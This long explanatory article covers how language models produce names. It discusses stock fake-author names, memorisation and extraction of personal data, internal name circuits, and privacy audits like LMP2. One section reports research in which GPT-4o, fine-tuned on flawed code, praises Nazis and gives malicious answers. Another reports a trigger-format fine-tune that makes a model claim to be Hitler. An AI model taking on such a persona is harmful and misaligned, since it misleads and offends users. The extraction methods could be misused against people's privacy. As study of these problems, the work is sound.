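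Brzozowski and Chung found these papers by searching for the fake journals, not for the names, so the total of 1,655 is not a count of papers with stock names. The most frequent author name, Elena Vasquez, appeared on only 77 of the 1,655, fewer than 5%. The other leading names, such as Liam Chen, had not stood out in the tests of the models. The records are good evidence of mass-produced fake papers, but weaker evidence that stock names dominate them.

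According to 404 Media's *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, a company that sold AI-generated medical research as human work listed an Elena Vasquez as its founder. An invented "Dr. Elena Vasquez" was also cited as the source of a false rumour on Facebook that a nurse killed by US Border Patrol agents had lost his job for misconduct.

Brzozowski and Chung point out that there are real people called Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. They found nobody with the stated name, field and employer in the cases they documented, but could not rule out that some stock names belong to real researchers. A reader who knows a software developer named Marcus Chen might think an invented biography describes that developer. The blogger Voss made a similar mistake when Claude kept producing the surname "Voss", and suspected that it had access to the user's name until a web search showed that other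 people got "Voss" too.

### Nazi leaders as dinner guests

A chat model can also produce extremist names for a different reason. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues found that a model trained to do one narrow task badly could start to praise Nazis. They called this emergent misalignment.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. There were 6,000 of these, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025). In each one, a user asked for code and the reply contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. When asked whom it would invite to a special dinner party, it named Adolf Hitler, a "misunderstood genius", and his propagandist Joseph Goebbels, as Futurism reported.

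The fine-tuned model gave malicious or dangerous answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never did. These rates cover every kind of bad answer, including advice that could injure the user, so they don't measure how often the model named a Nazi. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the study, Evans (2025) called admiration for the Nazis "pretty common" but gave no figure.

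Ordinary assistants behave differently. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six systems, including GPT, Claude and Grok, on whether Nazism was evil. None of the answers fell on the side of the scale favourable to Nazism, even though some of the simulated users said that history judges the Nazis too harshly.

### Why the model's character explains this better than name frequency

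The training examples were code, and none of them described Hitler as good company, so GPT-4o did not learn its answer by seeing his name more often. Its answers to questions that didn't call for a name also became malicious.

Evans explains the change through the character that a chat model adopts when it answers. A helpful assistant would rarely hide a flaw in someone's code, while a malicious one often would, so training on code with hidden flaws makes the malicious character more probable. For example, if a model starts with a 1% probability of a malicious character, which hides flaws half the time, and a 99% probability of a helpful one, which does so 1% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a single flawed reply raises the probability of the malicious character to about 34%. These numbers are made up, and real training moves in much smaller steps. The change in character also changes the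 model's answers about dinner guests.

Betley and colleagues tested this idea by changing the user's request. When the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class, a model trained on the same code gave almost no bad answers. However, in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4.1 and got bad answers 7.1% of the time when the questions included similar mentions of a class.

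*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that is strongest when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this pattern made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the fine-tuned versions behave better. Training the fine-tuned versions on about 120 examples of secure code also almost eliminated their bad answers.

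In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) studied a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B. Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf located the part of the model's internal representation that distinguishes a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking that part during the fine-tuning reduced bad answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. This is strong evidence for the persona explanation, though from only one model. The block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being taught, so it may have interfered with more than the persona.

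Training text still matters because models learn about villains from it. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns in four open models, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make the models malicious, but fine-tuning on AI-written questions and answers based on them did.

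The change may also involve more than a switch to a villain. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer questionnaires in the roles of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose the most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%, and its answers in any one role became less consistent. Training on secure code also raised the share of extreme ratings, but only to 48%. The harmful training seems to have damaged the model's ability to play distinct characters.

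The clearest link between persona and name comes from an experiment that Dubiński and colleagues repeated. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 harmless examples mixed with 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. When the researchers used that format to ask the model its name, 31% of its answers were Hitler. Without the format, it behaved normally. The model had inferred an identity from a set of facts rather than completed a familiar name.

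A model may not always need fine-tuning to produce the names of Nazis. *Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (Abram, 2026) found that one Claude model occasionally produced all-Nazi guest lists when the prompt contained numbers that extremists use as codes.

The amount written about a person could still affect which villain a malicious character names, with Hitler an obvious candidate, but these studies did not test that. GPT-2 XL wrote "B. Spencer" without playing a malicious character, because that continuation was slightly more probable than the others. A malicious persona would also affect answers that involve no names, so a few unrelated questions could help to distinguish it from an ordinary name completion.

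## Experiments on memorised names and personal details

GPT-2 XL almost certainly learned the name "Richard B. Spencer" from pages about him. The completion counts as memorised under one of the two most useful definitions but not the other.

### Two definitions of memorisation

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines extractable memorisation. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if the model produces it by greedy decoding when given a passage of k tokens that directly precedes it in the training text. Suppose a web page in the training text prints Orvane Pell's home address after the words "Orvane Pell lives at". The address is extractable if the model completes those words with it.

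Anyone who has the model and its training text can check this quickly. But common knowledge also meets the definition. A model that continues "Paris is the capital of" with "France" is reproducing a training string, but it did not learn this from any particular page.

Counterfactual memorisation filters out such cases. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that had a document in their training text with models that did not:

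mem(x) = A(trained with x) − A(trained without x)

Here x is the document and A is the models' average accuracy on it, the share of its tokens that they rank as most probable given the preceding text. If models trained with a page get 90% of its tokens right and models trained without it get 30%, the score is 0.6. A page that only repeats what other pages contain scores near zero, because models trained without it do about as well.

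Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three datasets, giving each model a random quarter of about two million documents. They did this because retraining a model for every document would take far too long. Each document was therefore in the training text of roughly 100 models and missing from the other 300. Among the news articles, an old press notice in capital letters scored 0.65 for memorisation, a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, and a stock-market notice written from a template scored 0.04.

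Repetition makes a string more likely to be extractable but lowers its counterfactual score. About 38,000 of the news articles had at least one near-copy in the dataset, and among these, the score fell as the number of copies rose (correlation −0.39). This difference matters for famous people because text about them often repeats their names.

### Both definitions applied to "Richard B. Spencer"

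With "Richard" as the context, "B. Spencer" is extractable if the training text contains the full name and the model produces "B. Spencer" by greedy decoding. The model did produce it, and the training text very likely contains the name, given how much the press wrote about Spencer.

However, it passes only weakly, because "B. Spencer" is only a few tokens long. "Trump" after "Donald" would pass in the same way. Carlini and colleagues tested strings of 50 tokens, about 25 words, which a model is unlikely to reproduce by accident unless they are very predictable.

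*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) uses a minimum probability instead of greedy decoding, set at 1% for names of four tokens. "B" has a 2.1% probability after "Richard", so the whole completion would reach 1% only if ". Spencer" followed "Richard B" at least 48% of the time. That probability is unknown.

To run the counterfactual test on a page that names Spencer, researchers would train many copies of GPT-2 XL with the page and many without it, then compare how well the two groups predict his name. If 1,000 pages name him and the probability of "B" is proportional to their number, removing one page would lower that probability from 2.1% to about 2.098%, so his name would add almost nothing to the page's score.

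Removing every page about the white supremacist from the training data would probably stop the model from completing the first name with his full name. But that would show only that the model learned his name from text about him, as it did with every other famous name it can write.

Both groups would need many models because "B" had such a low probability. The most probable token after "Richard" might differ between two models trained on identical text but with different random starting values. A change in the greedy output between one model trained with the page and one trained without it would therefore be weak evidence of the page's effect.

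No one has run this experiment, and training GPT-2 XL hundreds of times would be expensive. The predicted result depends on Spencer's name appearing on many pages. If it had appeared on only one, removing that page could have eliminated the completion, which would then count as memorised under both definitions. Since Spencer was in the national news, it is more reasonable to conclude that the completion is extractable but not counterfactually memorised, and that it reflects an association between a first name and a surname rather than a leaked record.

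### Names and contact details in GPT-2

GPT-2 did leak records of other people. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2 XL and used statistical signs of memorisation to select 1,800 of them. They confirmed 604 memorised examples by searching the web for matching passages and having OpenAI check the results against the training text.

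Memorised texts made up a third of those selected, but they are a smaller share of what GPT-2 normally writes, because the researchers had chosen texts that already looked memorised. The most common category was news, with 109 examples, followed by log files and error reports, with 79. Forty-six examples contained the names of individuals, and 32 contained contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. In one case the model produced a person's correct full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

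The count of 46 leaves out people named in national and international news, such as famous politicians. Under that rule, a completion with Richard B. Spencer's name would not have counted. The researchers were mainly interested in what they call k-eidetic memorisation, where a string can be extracted from the model even though it appears in at most k training documents. GPT-2 XL reproduced the usernames of six people from a chat log that appeared in only one document, so k was 1.

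A string can still occur many times within one document. One page in the training text listed the same web links repeatedly. GPT-2 XL reproduced every link that occurred at least 33 times, while the smallest GPT-2 reproduced none of them without extra help. A model could similarly memorise a name and phone number that a site prints at the foot of every page, even if nobody else ever wrote about that person.

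Some outputs combined unrelated memorised passages. In one, GPT-2 wrote a news article about the real murder of a woman in 2013 but named a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting as the killer. In another, it began with the memorised biography of a pornography producer and then falsely described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. These conflations are more harmful than an accurate copy of either source would have been. Neither definition of memorisation covers the false claims, because they did not appear in the training text.

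GPT-2 also reproduced material that websites had since removed. Most of the examples the researchers describe were trivial, such as error logs, but a model could also reproduce a deleted page about a person.

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

The GPT-2 study showed that language models can memorise text, but gave little idea of how much they memorise. For their 2022 paper, Carlini and colleagues gave models the beginnings of passages from their training text and checked whether the models reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They mainly tested GPT-Neo, a family of base models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using passages from the Pile, the public text collection it was trained on.

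Larger models memorised more, and the share of passages they completed exactly rose by 19 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. Passages were also easier to extract if they occurred more often in the training text or if the model was given a longer beginning. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

These percentages are high because the researchers chose many passages that appear more than once in the Pile, some of them hundreds of times. They estimate that the largest model memorised at least 1% of the whole collection.

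A larger model might also complete more passages because it is better at guessing. To check this, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2 models, which were trained on different text. GPT-2 XL completed about 6% of them, compared with 40% for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did only slightly better than smaller ones. GPT-2 XL's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated words and common phrases. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of the result for strings of 50 tokens, though it could explain far more for a string as short as a surname.

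These experiments differ most clearly from the one on first names in the length of their prompts. A prompt of 450 tokens may match only one document in the entire training text, whereas "Richard" matches every page that mentions anyone called Richard. In the earlier study of GPT-2, GPT-2 XL gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly after the prompt "3.14159", but gave the first 799 when the prompt also contained the word "pi". A first name alone is about the least specific prompt possible, so it is better suited to bringing out a link that many passages share than a particular memorised passage.

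### An email address and its owner

A model can memorise an email address without linking it to its owner. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested the two abilities separately. They define memorisation as producing the address when prompted with text from the training data, and association as producing it from a prompt written without access to that data, usually one containing the owner's name.

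The Pile includes a large collection of emails by employees of Enron, an American energy company. Huang and colleagues took 3,238 pairs of names and addresses from it. They excluded addresses at Enron itself, because nearly all of these consisted of a first name, a dot and a surname, which a model could easily guess. These are the results for the largest model they tested, a GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters:

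| What the prompt contained | Correct addresses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 tokens before the address | 177 | 5.47% |
| The 200 tokens before the address | 285 | 8.80% |
| The owner's name, in the best of four wordings | 40 | 1.24% |
| The owner's name, in each of the other three | 0 or 1 | 0.03% at most |

The most successful prompt imitated the layout of the original emails, so Huang and colleagues think most of its advantage came from memorised sequences rather than from a link between the name and the address. They conclude that the models memorise text well but are poor at associating an address with its owner, so a stranger who knows only someone's name has little chance of getting the address.

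Even the 8.80% may overstate memorisation. Of the 285 correct addresses, 243 followed a standard pattern, such as an initial and a surname, so the model could have worked out part of the address from the owner's name. Further clues about how the addresses were built raised the success rate to 37%, but a simple rule that builds addresses from names reached 47% with the same clues, which suggests that much of the model's success was inference rather than memorisation.

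Association is much stronger for well-known facts. The follow-up study *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) found that models were good at linking common-sense knowledge and much worse at linking email addresses to their owners. The completions of first names fit this pattern. A famous person's first name and surname occur together in thousands of differently worded sentences, while a private email address may occur near its owner's name only a few times, always in the same layout.

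### Newer tests of personal information

Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that earlier tests counted many good guesses as leaks. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models on email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. The models had between 560 million and 13 billion parameters, and all were trained on a public collection of web pages.

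Luo and colleagues measured how much of the answer the prompt already gave away:

c = length of the longest string shared by prompt and answer / length of the answer

For example, if a page prints a ten-digit fax number and then a phone number that shares only its first eight digits, c is 0.8. A model can copy those eight digits from the fax number and get the last two right by a lucky guess.

When given the text that came before each detail, the largest model reproduced 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. The average c was 0.85 for the phone numbers it got right and 0.18 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only cases with c below 0.5, the success rate dropped to almost zero in every language.

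Prompts based on the owner's name worked even less often, recovering at most 0.06% of the email addresses. About 80% of the recovered addresses were Gmail addresses, and most of them closely resembled the owner's name. If the prompt contained enough clues, the models could also produce correct details that were not in their training text and so could not have been memorised.

This result is consistent with the finding that GPT-2 leaked a real person's contact details. Carlini and colleagues searched hundreds of thousands of outputs for the worst cases, while Luo and colleagues measured how often a given person's details come out. The average rate can be low even if a few people's phone numbers leak, and those leaks are still serious for the people affected.

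Tiwari and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about names. They start from Bayes' rule, where p is the prompt and s is the string that follows:

P(s | p) = P(s) × P(p | s) / P(p)

A string s can have a high probability after a prompt p because s is common everywhere, which makes P(s) large, or because s is closely tied to p. In one of their examples, a model writes "John Doe" after "The murder was committed by". The name is a common placeholder, so the model could produce it without having memorised that sentence. They therefore divide P(s | p) by the average probability of s after thousands of random passages from the training data, and call the string memorised only if the ratio is high.

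They applied this to LLaMA and OPT, two families of base models with up to 13 billion parameters. As many as 90% of the names that counted as extractable failed the stricter test, and many of these were the names of politicians, celebrities and countries. The share depends on the threshold the researchers set for the ratio. In a smaller experiment with 50 strings, the ratio correlated at 0.71 with the counterfactual score, so it is a useful but inexact substitute.

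Nobody has calculated the ratio for GPT-2 XL and "B. Spencer", and the result is hard to predict. These words rarely follow a random passage, which should make the ratio high and count in favour of memorisation. But the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski is also rare in random text, and its ratio is only 3.0 in the published list of examples, where the highest is 4,052, for a fragment of computer code.

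In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) applied the counterfactual approach to medical sentences in English, Spanish, French and Italian. Most scores were near zero, but 5–8% of the sentences in English and Italian showed measurable memorisation. These figures are weak evidence about text generation, because the models sorted sentences by length instead of writing text.

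*EL-MIA* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether a particular name was in a particular sentence of the training data. The study trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters on sentences with personal details, then swapped a single detail for another of the same type. Existing methods were poor at telling the true detail from the substitute. Comparing each candidate's probability with those of a few similar names or numbers helped. Without such a comparison, a high probability may mean only that the name is common.

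None of these studies covers the much larger chat models that most people use. Testing for memorisation under either definition also requires access to the training text, which the companies behind the leading chat models do not publish. The low rates for email addresses and phone numbers are therefore good evidence about base models of up to 13 billion parameters, but weaker evidence about current products. Larger models have memorised more in earlier tests, so the rates may be higher in those products.

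### The path from a first name to a surname

Researchers have also looked inside models to see how one name leads to another. GPT-2 and most later language models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each token starts as a vector, and every layer adds to it.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, began with the simplest case, a transformer without any layers. Its scores for the next token are

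z = W_U × W_E × t

where t marks the current token, W_E turns it into a vector and W_U turns that vector into scores. Such a model sees only the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often each token follows each other token. Larger transformers still contain this direct path alongside their layers. Elhage and colleagues think it often stores pairs that no rule of grammar would predict, and their example is "Obama" after "Barack".

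The direct path could help to produce the "B" after "Richard", but not the "Spencer" after "Richard B.", because the current token is then the full stop, which can come before almost any word. The model has to use information from earlier tokens, which is carried to the current token by parts of a layer called attention heads. In a transformer with one layer of these heads, Elhage and colleagues found that an earlier token can change what is likely to follow the current one. An earlier "Richard" could therefore make "Spencer" more likely after the full stop.

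That account of the Spencer completion is plausible but untested. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers, and GPT-2 XL has many more. Shwartz and colleagues measured the model's output but not its internal activity.

The direct path also works best when the first name is a single token. If the model receives "Emilee" as "Emi" and "lee", the path starts from "lee", which can also appear in other names. Attention heads then have to combine the tokens. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, observed this in Google's Gemma 2 models, where early heads gather a name into its last token and later heads retrieve facts about it.

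Which names remain whole differs between models and between groups of people. Nayeem and Rafiei, whose study of name tokens from September 2026 came up earlier, found 23,095 first names that are a single token in at least one of the twelve vocabularies. DeepSeek's vocabulary had 4,998 of them and that of Aya, a multilingual model family, had 20,020. They also used Florida voter records to see who typically has these names. Among 7,469 of the more frequent names, these shares were a single token in at least one vocabulary:

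| Names borne mostly by | Share with a single token |
|---|---|
| Men | 49.8% |
| Women | 25.7% |
| White Americans | 47.2% |
| Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders | 46.4% |
| Black Americans | 17.6% |

Common names and short names are more likely to be one token, which accounts for part of the gap. After the researchers adjusted for frequency and length, the odds of being one token were still 0.42 times as high for names typical of Black Americans as for names typical of white Americans, and 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's.

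Frequency here means the number of Florida voters with the name, not how often the name occurs in the text that developers used to build the vocabularies. The remaining gap could therefore reflect whom people write about. Nayeem and Rafiei say they could not observe how often each name occurred in training, and they do not treat tokenisation as the sole cause of differences between names. They also did not test surnames, so it is unknown whether a model is more likely to complete a first name with a real person's full name when the first name is a single token.

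### Signals for familiar and unfamiliar names

Once a model has a full name, it may state facts about the person. Ferrando and colleagues found internal signals that help determine whether a model answers or declines. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong.

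They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Across all four types, one component was active almost only for known subjects and another almost only for unknown ones. For example, "Michael Jordan" activated the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

The researchers changed these signals to see whether they affected the answers. They gave the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model 100 questions about unknown subjects. When they strengthened the "unknown" signal, the model refused to answer almost every time, and it also declined a question about a well-known basketball player. Blocking that signal greatly reduced refusals. Strengthening the "known" signal had only a slight effect overall, but in one case it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player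 who does not exist. Without the change, the model had declined to answer.

The "unknown" signal seems to work by weakening the attention heads that retrieve facts about a name. If it fails to activate, the model may fabricate plausible details. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B, so the signal may be only part of the explanation there. The researchers found the signal in the base model, but it also controlled refusals in the chat model, which suggests that the further training made use of a signal that already existed.

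*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested Bielik, a Polish language model, on well-known, little-known and invented names. An internal measure of familiarity separated well-known from little-known real names almost perfectly, scoring between 0.97 and 1.00. But familiarity was separate from factual reliability, so a model can recognise a name and still be wrong about the person. A smaller test on two Gemma 4 models gave a similar result.

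A model can also switch to a better-known person with a similar name. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) describes a prompt about Elon Ganor, a photo artist and technology entrepreneur, that led a model to answer "Elon Musk". The shared first name was only part of the cause of this conflation. As the prompt passed through the layers, descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur" also activated associations with Musk, until his surname became far more probable than Ganor's.

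Fame alone does not seem to cause such mistakes. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used 2,925 questions about scientists to study how models choose between two candidates. Every model tested made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. For one Claude setting, the error rate was 17.4% in those cases and 34.2% in the others. The study attributes the errors to specific links between a person and an institution, award, role or field, which can outweigh the detail in the question that rules that person out.

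## Audits of what models associate with a full name

The completion "Richard B. Spencer" contains only a name. In an audit, researchers start from a full name and test which facts a language model associates with it, such as a birthplace, a job or a criminal conviction. They look for a fact in any wording, whereas most of the memorisation experiments looked for particular strings from the training text.

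### How WikiMem tests for a fact

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a set of more than 5,000 probe sentences about people. They cover 243 properties from the public database Wikidata, including occupation, blood type and "convicted of". Each sentence has gaps for a name and a value. Filled in, one might read "Orvane Pell's occupation is goalkeeper". For every property, Staufer collected 100 values from other people in the database, such as "nurse" and "carpenter", as false answers.

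The model doesn't have to write anything in this test. A program gives it each complete sentence and adds up how improbable the model finds the tokens:

L(name, v) = −Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

Here v is the value, and a lower L means a more probable sentence.

Ranking the values by L alone would favour common answers. Suppose that after "Orvane Pell's occupation is", a model gives "teacher" a probability of 4% and "goalkeeper" 2%. After "This person's occupation is", it gives "teacher" 5% and "goalkeeper" 0.1%. Pell's name makes "goalkeeper" 20 times as probable and "teacher" slightly less probable, so the program ranks "goalkeeper" first after correcting for the neutral subject.

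A second correction uses scrambled names, such as "Enaj Doe" and "Jane Eod" for "Jane Doe". If "Orvane Lepl" makes "goalkeeper" just as probable as "Orvane Pell" does, the model is responding to the look of the name and not to the man. The full score is

s(v) = [L(this person, v) − L(name, v)] − average of [L(this person, v) − L(similar name, v)]

Staufer gave both parts equal weight, so the terms for "this person" cancel out. The final ranking depends on how much better a value fits the real name than it fits similar names. This removes much of what a model could guess from the name's appearance.

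Staufer calls a fact memorised if a true value gets the highest score. Neither definition in the section on memorisation experiments applies, because the test measures an association and involves no training text.

### Results for 200 people in Wikidata

Staufer tested what 15 open models associate with the names of 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The tests covered occupation, languages, place of birth, gender and citizenship. Llama 3.1 8B ranked a true value first in 38.8% of the tests for the well-known people and 22.4% for the others. All the models did better on the well-known group. Even the lesser-known people had Wikidata entries, so the rates would probably be lower for most people.

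The result also depends heavily on the wording. Each fact had 11 versions of its probe sentence, and the 38.8% is the success rate across all versions. If a fact counts as correct when at least one version succeeds, the rate for well-known people rises above 80%. Someone who gets a wrong answer about a person may still get the right one by rephrasing the question.

### LMP2 and models behind an interface

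WikiMem needs the model's probabilities for sentences the auditor wrote, but companies that sell access to a model usually return only the text it generates, sometimes with the probabilities of that text. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) therefore turns the probes into a completion task. Its browser tool, LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), lets people audit their own names.

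A user enters a full name, chooses some features and types in the true answers. If the user is a Portuguese citizen, the tool sends a sentence such as "Jane Doe's country of citizenship is Po" and tells the model to output only the corrected last word. It uses five wordings, then repeats each with 20 random two-letter beginnings in place of "Po", so one feature with one true answer takes 105 requests.

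LMP2 then counts how often the model produced each value. Where token probabilities are available, as with GPT-4o, it also uses their average after correcting for a neutral subject, but the count has 95% of the weight in the ranking. It also calculates a confidence score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more one value dominates, so it measures consistency and not accuracy.

LMP2 leaves out WikiMem's comparison with similar names, so it counts a good guess from a Portuguese-looking name as an association. On the same Llama model, WikiMem put the correct gender first in 5.6% of tests and the LMP2 method in 53.9%. The comparison with similar names may explain WikiMem's low figure better than safety training, which Staufer had suspected was the cause, because "Jane Eod" suggests a woman about as strongly as "Jane Doe" does.

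### Famous people and people who do not exist

Staufer and Morehouse used this method to test eight models on 50 features of 100 famous people and 100 invented ones. Five of the models were commercial, including GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Grok-3, and the other three were small open models.

The researchers invented people by combining common first names and surnames from different countries. They then searched Google for each name, and for versions with changed vowels, to exclude names that resembled a real person's. A model can't have memorised anything about someone who doesn't exist, so its answers must come from the name or from its defaults.

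Most models were clearly more confident about the famous people than about the invented names, though the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. The mixed origins of the invented names may explain part of this difference. A Swedish first name with a Korean surname gives conflicting clues about language and citizenship, while the parts of most real names fit together better. The results for invented names therefore probably understate how much a model can infer from an ordinary name.

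Models gave some confident answers about people who do not exist. Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, report that models defaulted to "ambidextrous" for handedness and "+1" for a phone number, most often when the name was invented. Only Ministral 8B spread its answers almost evenly. Other defaults included "blonde" for hair colour and "bisexual" for sexual orientation, which could be a sensitive false claim about a real person with that name.

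High confidence did not guarantee accuracy for famous people either. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, where precision is the share of its selected answers that matched a true one:

| Feature | Confidence | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Political party | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Convicted of | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Phone number | 0.83 | 0.16 |
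| Net worth | 0.85 | 0.01 |

More than a third of GPT-4o's answers about convictions did not match the record. Some of these may have been correct but worded differently, because the scoring also rejected "doctorate" where Wikidata had "Doctor of Philosophy". But the probe can also lead to false accusations, because the phrase "is convicted of" presupposes a crime.

The scoring could also be too generous, because it accepted answers that an automatic measure rated as similar to the truth. Grok-3 scored 0.91 on phone numbers, but models often answered "+1", so the score more likely reflects matching country codes than leaked numbers.

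### What EU residents found under their own names

Staufer and Morehouse first surveyed 155 EU residents about the idea of such a tool. Sixty per cent wanted to use it, and fewer than 5% believed a language model could not answer personal questions about them. They were most concerned about a model producing their phone number, home address or medical conditions.

Another 303 people then ran LMP2 on their own names, with GPT-4o as the model. Each chose three features and judged whether the answers were right. The top answer was correct 45% of the time, and accuracy was at least 60% on 11 of the 50 features. GPT-4o did best on gender, at 94.4%, followed by sexual orientation at 82.9% and native language at 77.8%. It was right about 74% of the time on both eye colour and hair colour.

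Two of the 11 features are based on very few answers. Eight participants checked GPT-4o's estimate of how many people they had killed, and seven of the estimates were correct, presumably because they were zero. "Awards received" qualified with two correct answers out of three.

The 45% average also depends on which features people chose, and most chose gender, language, appearance and other mild details. Fewer than 3% chose their phone number or medical conditions, although these had worried the survey group most. GPT-4o got none of the four phone numbers or nine medical conditions right.

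Participants considered 4% of the outputs a privacy violation and 87% not a violation, and were unsure about the rest. The share they considered violations was only slightly higher for correct answers, at 5%. Yet 72% of participants said they would want personal data that popular models generate about them to be erased or corrected.

These answers are compatible because the questions were different. Participants judged privacy one output at a time, and the output was often something like an eye colour, so the 87% is weak evidence about how people would react to a false conviction. Even among the features participants chose, sexual orientation drew more complaints than most, with six of 61 participants calling the output a violation. The question about erasure covered any personal data a model might generate, and it followed a short explanation of the EU's "right to be forgotten". Participants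 gave ownership of their data, possible misuse and errors as reasons for wanting control.

### How much of the accuracy could be guessing

GPT-4o was right about sexual orientation for 51 of the 61 people who chose this feature, according to the published counts, but accuracy this high can be achieved without using names at all. A program that always answered "heterosexual" would do equally well if ten of the 61 had another orientation. If only six did, it would do better than GPT-4o, with 55 right.

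Staufer and Morehouse argue that GPT-4o was not simply naming the most common answer. Its accuracy remained fairly high for people with less common traits, such as blue eyes, whereas a program that always answered "brown" would be wrong about everyone with blue eyes. The handedness results also support this narrow point, because GPT-4o was right about only one of 17 people, and always answering "right-handed" would almost certainly have done better.

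However, LMP2 gives the model another clue by sending the first two letters of the true answer. If a participant enters "blue", GPT-4o receives a sentence ending in "bl". The random beginnings always contain a vowel, so "bl" appears only when the participant's own answer starts that way. A model with no information about the person could easily complete the sentence with "blue". Similarly, "he" suggests "heterosexual" and "fe" suggests "female".

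The correction for a neutral subject should reduce this problem, since a model would also complete "bl" as "blue" for an unnamed person. But the correction affects only the part of the ranking with 5% of the weight. A better control would repeat each participant's probes, with the same two letters, under an invented name. If "blue" still came first, the participant's name would have contributed nothing to that result.

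GPT-4o's accuracy was 50.3% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28.4% for those who thought it did not. This is good evidence of inference from the name itself, because a Portuguese name can suggest a native language, a citizenship and perhaps a hair colour without any text about the person.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 45.6% for participants with rare names and 50.0% for those with common names. If it had memorised facts about these participants, it should have been more accurate for rare names, which fewer people share.

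However, accuracy was higher for details that participants had seen or put online (60.8%) than for other details (32.2%). Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that inference is not the whole explanation. But gender and native language are easy to guess and often online, which could produce much of the gap. Occupation is harder to guess, and 25 of 30 participants said theirs was online, yet GPT-4o got only two occupations right. LMP2 tends to cut answers down to one word, which may have lowered that score.

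A correct full date of birth would be much stronger evidence of memorisation. There are about 35,000 days in 96 years, so Staufer and colleagues put the chance of guessing a complete date at less than 1 in 35,000. GPT-4o had a precision of 0.83 on famous people's birth dates, and the researchers conclude that these dates were probably in its training data.

That conclusion is plausible, since famous people's birthdays appear on many web pages, but the audit makes the date easier to guess than the odds imply. The tool supplies the first two digits of the true date. If these are the day of the month, only about 1,150 dates remain. LMP2 also tends to shorten dates, and its scoring accepts similar answers. The published results list a recall of 0.00 beside the precision of 0.83. Recall is the share of true values that the model found, so these two figures are inconsistent for a fact with one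 true value.

For the EU residents, GPT-4o got two of 44 birth dates right. Getting two complete dates right by chance would be very unlikely, but the participants may have been judging shortened dates.

### Shared names and added context

An audit by name works best if only one person has that name. Staufer and colleagues warn that someone who shares a name with a well-known person may get facts about that person instead. For example, if a dentist named Orvane Pell shared his name with a famous goalkeeper, his audit might show that the model confidently associates the name with "goalkeeper" because of the other Pell.

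The LMP2 studies did not measure how often this happens. The similar accuracy for common and rare names is little reassurance, because people who share a name usually share a gender and often a language. In Wang and Song's more direct experiment, one of three models sometimes gave an ordinary person the occupation of a celebrity with the same full name.

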